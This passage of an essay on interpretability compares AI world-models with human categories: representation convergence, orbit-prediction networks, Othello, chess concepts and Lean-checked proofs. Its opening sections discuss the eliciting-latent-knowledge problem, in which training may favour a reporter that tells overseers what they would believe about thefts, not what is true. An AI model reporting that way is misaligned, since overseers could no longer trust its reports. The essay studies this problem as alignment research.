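If all 1,000 training cases are like those in the first two rows, a translator and a simulator both get all 1,000 right. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should still think so afterwards, and a million more cases of the same kind wouldn't change that. But if 10 of the 1,000 cases were thefts that fooled the people who checked them, the translator would match only 990 of the answers marked correct and the simulator would match all 1,000, so training would favour the simulator.

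The owners could stage some thefts and label the answers correctly. That would rule out a reporter that simulates someone watching the screen. It wouldn't rule out one that simulates the owners, who know about the thefts they staged but could be fooled by a cleverer one. This reporter and an honest one agree on every case anyone has checked but disagree on some unchecked cases, as "green" and "grue" do.

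Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered rewarding simpler reporters, hoping that translating the system's concepts would be simpler than simulating a human, but it may not be. If the system tracks atoms and has no category for diamonds, a translator has to work out which arrangements of atoms people would call "the diamond in the vault". A simulator needs a model of how people think, but the system may already contain one. As the system's concepts get stranger, they get harder to translate, but simulating a person may not get any harder.

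Later work has made the problem more practical but has not solved it. Chalmers notes that a common way to read a system's states is to train a small program to recognise them, which requires researchers to know which propositions are true. They know this in a board game but often not in realistic cases. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to answer ordinary English questions about another model's inner states. The same year, Millicent Li and colleagues found that descriptions produced by similar methods often reflected information the describing model already contained, rather than what the other model represented.

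Researchers can guard against that by changing the inner states and seeing whether the description changes too. This test alone wouldn't expose a simulator, because a simulator also uses the system's states to work out what the camera shows. The vault's owners would have to change what the system represents about the diamond without changing what it represents about the picture, and for that they would first need to know which state was about the diamond.

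## Tests of AI world-models against human categories

Even without knowing what any of an AI system's inner states represents, researchers can check whether those states are arranged like those of a person or another system. Many experiments on how AI systems categorize the world begin with this comparison.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. The third number in one network's list may have nothing to do with the third number in another's, so researchers can't usefully compare the lists directly. They can instead measure how far apart the lists for two inputs are within each network. If photographs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other, the networks have similar patterns of distances, even if the numbers in their lists differ.

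Even if the distances between concepts match perfectly across two systems, the mapping from one system to the other can be wrong. Suppose one system represents red as 1, orange as 2 and yellow as 3, and another represents them as 3, 2 and 1. In both systems, red and orange are 1 apart, orange and yellow are 1 apart, and red and yellow are 2 apart. But someone who learned to read the first system's states and used the same key on the second would mistake red for yellow.

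Adding more colours helps a little. If the first system also represents pink by 0, then pink is 1 away from red and 3 away from yellow, so swapping red and yellow would change the distances. But reversing the whole row from pink to yellow would still leave them unchanged. Distances can identify each item only if the pattern has no such symmetry.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem for Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman objected that any collection with enough things in it has a given structure under some relation. We could call a teapot and a cup "1 apart", the cup and a spoon "1 apart", and the teapot and the spoon "2 apart". These objects would then have the same structure as red, orange and yellow. So if we know only that the world has a certain structure, we know little more than how many things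 it contains.

The usual reply is that the relations must be real, not arbitrary lists of pairs. Distances inside a network can meet this condition if the network relies on them, for example by giving similar answers to inputs that are close together. But then we need to know what produces the states and what the network does with them, which we can't learn from the pattern of distances. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that measures of how representations vary together can't determine which of two things that occur together a state is about, such as "red" or "ripe" in the tomato-sorting machine. The paper recommends studying what a system uses its representations for.

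Experimenters give both systems the same photographs, so they know which state each photograph produced. This supplies some of the information missing from the pattern. A match then shows that the two systems treat the same photographs as alike, but it doesn't show why.

### Whether AI systems converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks with different training data and purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it and the ten other captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. The score is the average share that matched, with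 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.01 for chance.

Better language models agreed more with vision models. But the score reached only 0.16, so on average they shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that different AI models' representations should converge, because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, and because large networks tend to find simple solutions. In a test on colour, the distances between colour words in language models roughly matched how different the colours look to people. So did distances based only on which colours occur near each other in photographs. However, the paper's mathematical argument assumes that each way of observing an event preserves all the information about it, and the paper acknowledges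 that captions and pictures don't. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. If each representation contains thousands of numbers and there are only a thousand pictures, some numbers in one network will correlate with some in the other by chance. Researchers also usually report the score for the best-matching pair of layers, which is the highest of 768 scores if one network has 24 layers and the other has 32.

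To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the score many times. Suppose that the real score is 0.30 and that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed 0.25. The corrected score is

(0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.07

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, a common measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's quality before the correction and 0.45 after it. The corrected similarity also no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour score still rose, with a correlation of about 0.85. So better models seemed to match more closely on which pictures were neighbours, but not on how far apart the pictures were.

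In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned even this agreement, because among 1,024 pictures the ten nearest may not be very near. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures, which is still far above chance. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption with one about the same make.

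When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable regardless of the collection's size. They concluded that text and images lead to the same broad categories but to different arrangements within them. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. But another of their results suggests that the differences aren't confined to arrangements within categories. Within a single category, a vision model and a language model reached 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models, but only 51–58% over all the pictures together.

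Even strong agreement may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models with random settings had a similarity score of 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Networks with the same design apparently process inputs in similar ways even before training. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the training procedure and the objective determine which kinds of agreement reliably recur across training runs.

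Trained models may also agree because their data came from people, who took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording. If two models both group dogs together, they may have learned this from the same human habits. The giants and the philosophers in *Micromégas* had better evidence, because they had measured the Moon's distance independently. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of text and images agree but rejects the appeal to Plato. It objects that events in the world aren't themselves a representation, so representations can't converge on them. Huh and colleagues could reply that models converge on an accurate representation of those events, but to show this they would need evidence of accuracy as well as agreement.

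### Ratings of what people sense

Another way to compare a language model with people is to ask both the same questions. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared model and human ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. They covered qualities such as how pleasant a thing is, as well as how strongly people experience it through a sense such as smell or by moving part of the body.

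The models were most like people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less like them on sensory features, and least like them on movement. Models that had learned from images as well as text were closer to people on visual features. According to a summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the researchers compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from both, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned only from text. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the images may not account for the whole improvement. But a general improvement would less clearly explain why the gain appeared on visual features in particular.

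All four models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The results resemble those of the blind participants who reasoned well about colour but often didn't know the colour of a banana. A model that underestimates how strongly people experience roses through smell is wrong about people, but could still correctly identify the chemicals roses give off. The study therefore measures how well text conveys human experience, which is only a small part of the information a model might have about roses.

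### Orbits without gravity

A system can also make excellent predictions without using the concepts humans use to explain them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

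They then tested whether the network had discovered Newton's law of gravitation, according to which the force between two bodies is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the network further to give the force on a planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, and its answers for the remaining points were poor. In a larger test, they gave it forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five didn't mention distance at all. A simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law.

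The formulas show that the network hadn't organised its information about orbits in a way that made forces easy to learn. They aren't evidence that it had learned five strange laws, because a program that searches for a formula will find one even in answers that follow no law.

One possible explanation is that orbits don't always reveal the law behind them. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) points out that two different force laws can produce the same circular motion. For example, if the pull at distance r is 1/r² under one law and r under another, both give a pull of 1 at a distance of 1, so a planet circling at that distance moves identically under both. At a distance of 2, the first pull is 1/4 and the second is 2. But Vafa and colleagues simulated planets at many distances and on many elliptical orbits, so their data could distinguish these laws.

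Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random list of numbers. The network therefore started training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate map of positions, it could hardly calculate a distance, let alone a force.

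The rounding may have made things worse. If the time step Δt is short, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The last term contains all the information about gravity. For the Earth and a time step of one week, it is about 0.0145 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Each of the 7,000 intervals was about 0.0143 times that distance wide. So gravity's effect from one week to the next was about as large as the rounding, and a network would have to combine many weeks of data to measure it well.

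Liu and colleagues gave their networks exact coordinates and added noise during training to make the predictions stable. They report that networks with access to a long history of positions fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have. Networks that could use only the most recent positions developed representations of force. This shows that a network's design can lead it to one frame or the other. But the researchers who limited the network's memory already knew that Newton's law needs only the present state and what a representation of force would look like.

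Vafa and colleagues retrained the network before testing it on forces, which could have damaged knowledge it already had. *The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) takes up this problem. The network's poor answers are therefore clearer evidence that it couldn't readily use Newton's law than that it represented nothing like force.

Vafa and colleagues studied Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, to learn more about what replaces human concepts in AI models. They trained models on lists of moves and then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models seemed to group positions by which moves were possible next. Such a model could correctly judge the claim that White can play in the corner but be unable to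 judge whether Black is ahead.

Researchers may also miss a concept because they are looking for it in the wrong terms. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier study by Neel Nanda and colleagues, in which researchers' success in reading the Othello board from a model's states depended on how they described the discs. They could classify the discs as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, just as someone who knows which way an English speaker is facing can turn "left" into "north". A researcher who tried only black and white might have concluded that the model had no good representation of the board.

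### What a model is ready to say

Othello has few enough categories for researchers to guess which ones a model uses. For a language model, they need a method that suggests labels for its internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (July 2026), describes one such method, the "Jacobian lens". Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens measures how changing an inner state affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. If strengthening a state tends to make the word "tomato" more likely, the lens labels the state "tomato", which means the model is ready to use that word, whether or not it does.

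The research team argues that these states work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think explains conscious access in humans. On this theory, a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech, reasoning and planning, while most of it remains automatic. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the states in a band of the model's intermediate layers. They are leading supporters of the theory, and they discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is well informed but not fully independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download, and adds that the result does not show whether Anthropic's model has experiences.

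The lens labels a model's states with words the model can write, so it is good at finding content that overlaps with human vocabulary. Its main limitation for comparing categories is that a state that fits no word might get a misleading label or none. Such a state could carry alien content or do routine work like getting the grammar right, and we can't determine which from the lens alone.

A label also doesn't show whether the model represents a claim as true. A state labelled "diamond" might represent a diamond or, as with the simulator in the vault example, only what a person watching the screen would say. Chalmers's example of "kill" and "humans" shows that a list of words doesn't identify beliefs.

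### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a concept from an AI system through examples, even if they have no word for it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond what chess players already knew. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

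The grandmasters seem to have acquired AlphaZero's concept rather than just a rough human equivalent. Cappelen and Dever call this integration, and it counts against the idea that a being whose frame lacks a concept can never acquire it. But four people are a very small sample, and players can improve at unfamiliar puzzles through practice alone. A stricter test would use positions in which AlphaZero's concept and the nearest familiar principle lead to different moves. Players who had learned only to be more careful would do no better on these than before.

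The study also provides little evidence about concepts that the method failed to extract. AlphaZero may have some that no grandmaster could learn, just as the nine-year-olds in Nagel's example could never learn some of ours. But the same rules define winning for both AlphaZero and human players, so a grandmaster who doesn't understand why AlphaZero gives up a bishop can still play on from the position many times and see which side wins.

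### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers an even better common test, because a correct proof settles a question. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company tried an internal model on ten research problems in February, and warns that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. An expert may need weeks to follow a long argument and may still miss a mistake.

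A proof assistant such as Lean can replace much of that work. People or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier steps. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten old problems, including two posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI, an AI system produced the mathematical arguments, while people helped write them up and put them into Lean. Authors can write "sorry" in Lean in place of a missing step, but Quartz reports that the files contained no such placeholders. In October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs.

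The check works whatever goes on inside the system that found the proof. The system could have concepts that no mathematician shares, or reach the argument in a way that nobody could follow, and each step would still be either valid or not. The system's reliability doesn't matter either. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten solved problems, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. That number would matter to someone deciding whether to trust the system's unproved claims, but it doesn't affect the ten proofs, because a valid proof from a system that usually fails is still valid. The visitor who tested the host with a glass box was in a weaker position, because even a million correct answers couldn't rule out a trick.

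What Lean can't check is whether the formal theorem says what mathematicians meant. Take the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone defined "prime" carelessly, so that every odd number counted as prime, the proof would take one line:

n = 1 + (n − 1)

When n is even, 1 and n − 1 are both odd. Lean would accept the proof, but nobody would learn anything about primes from it. Real mistakes can be harder to notice. For example, in Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a familiar-looking formula may not have its usual meaning.

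Someone therefore has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem and compare them with the original problem. This is the translator's task again, but much smaller, since a reader might need to understand two pages of definitions instead of a hundred-page proof. Mathematicians also have to judge whether a result is important, whether it is new, and whether its proof contains an idea they can use elsewhere. They may accept that a theorem is true without understanding why.

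Few claims outside mathematics allow such a test. If the visitor's instruments record the light from the host's two tomatoes, a proof could show that tomatoes with those readings would look the same color to humans, but not that the instruments were working or that the readings came from the right tomatoes.

The test also depends on accepting the logic behind it. Much of the mathematics that people have written in Lean relies on the law of excluded middle, so an intuitionist might reject some proofs that Lean accepts. But Lean can list the axioms that any proof depends on. The intuitionist could use this list to identify the proofs she accepts and, for the rest, the axiom she and the classical mathematician disagree about.
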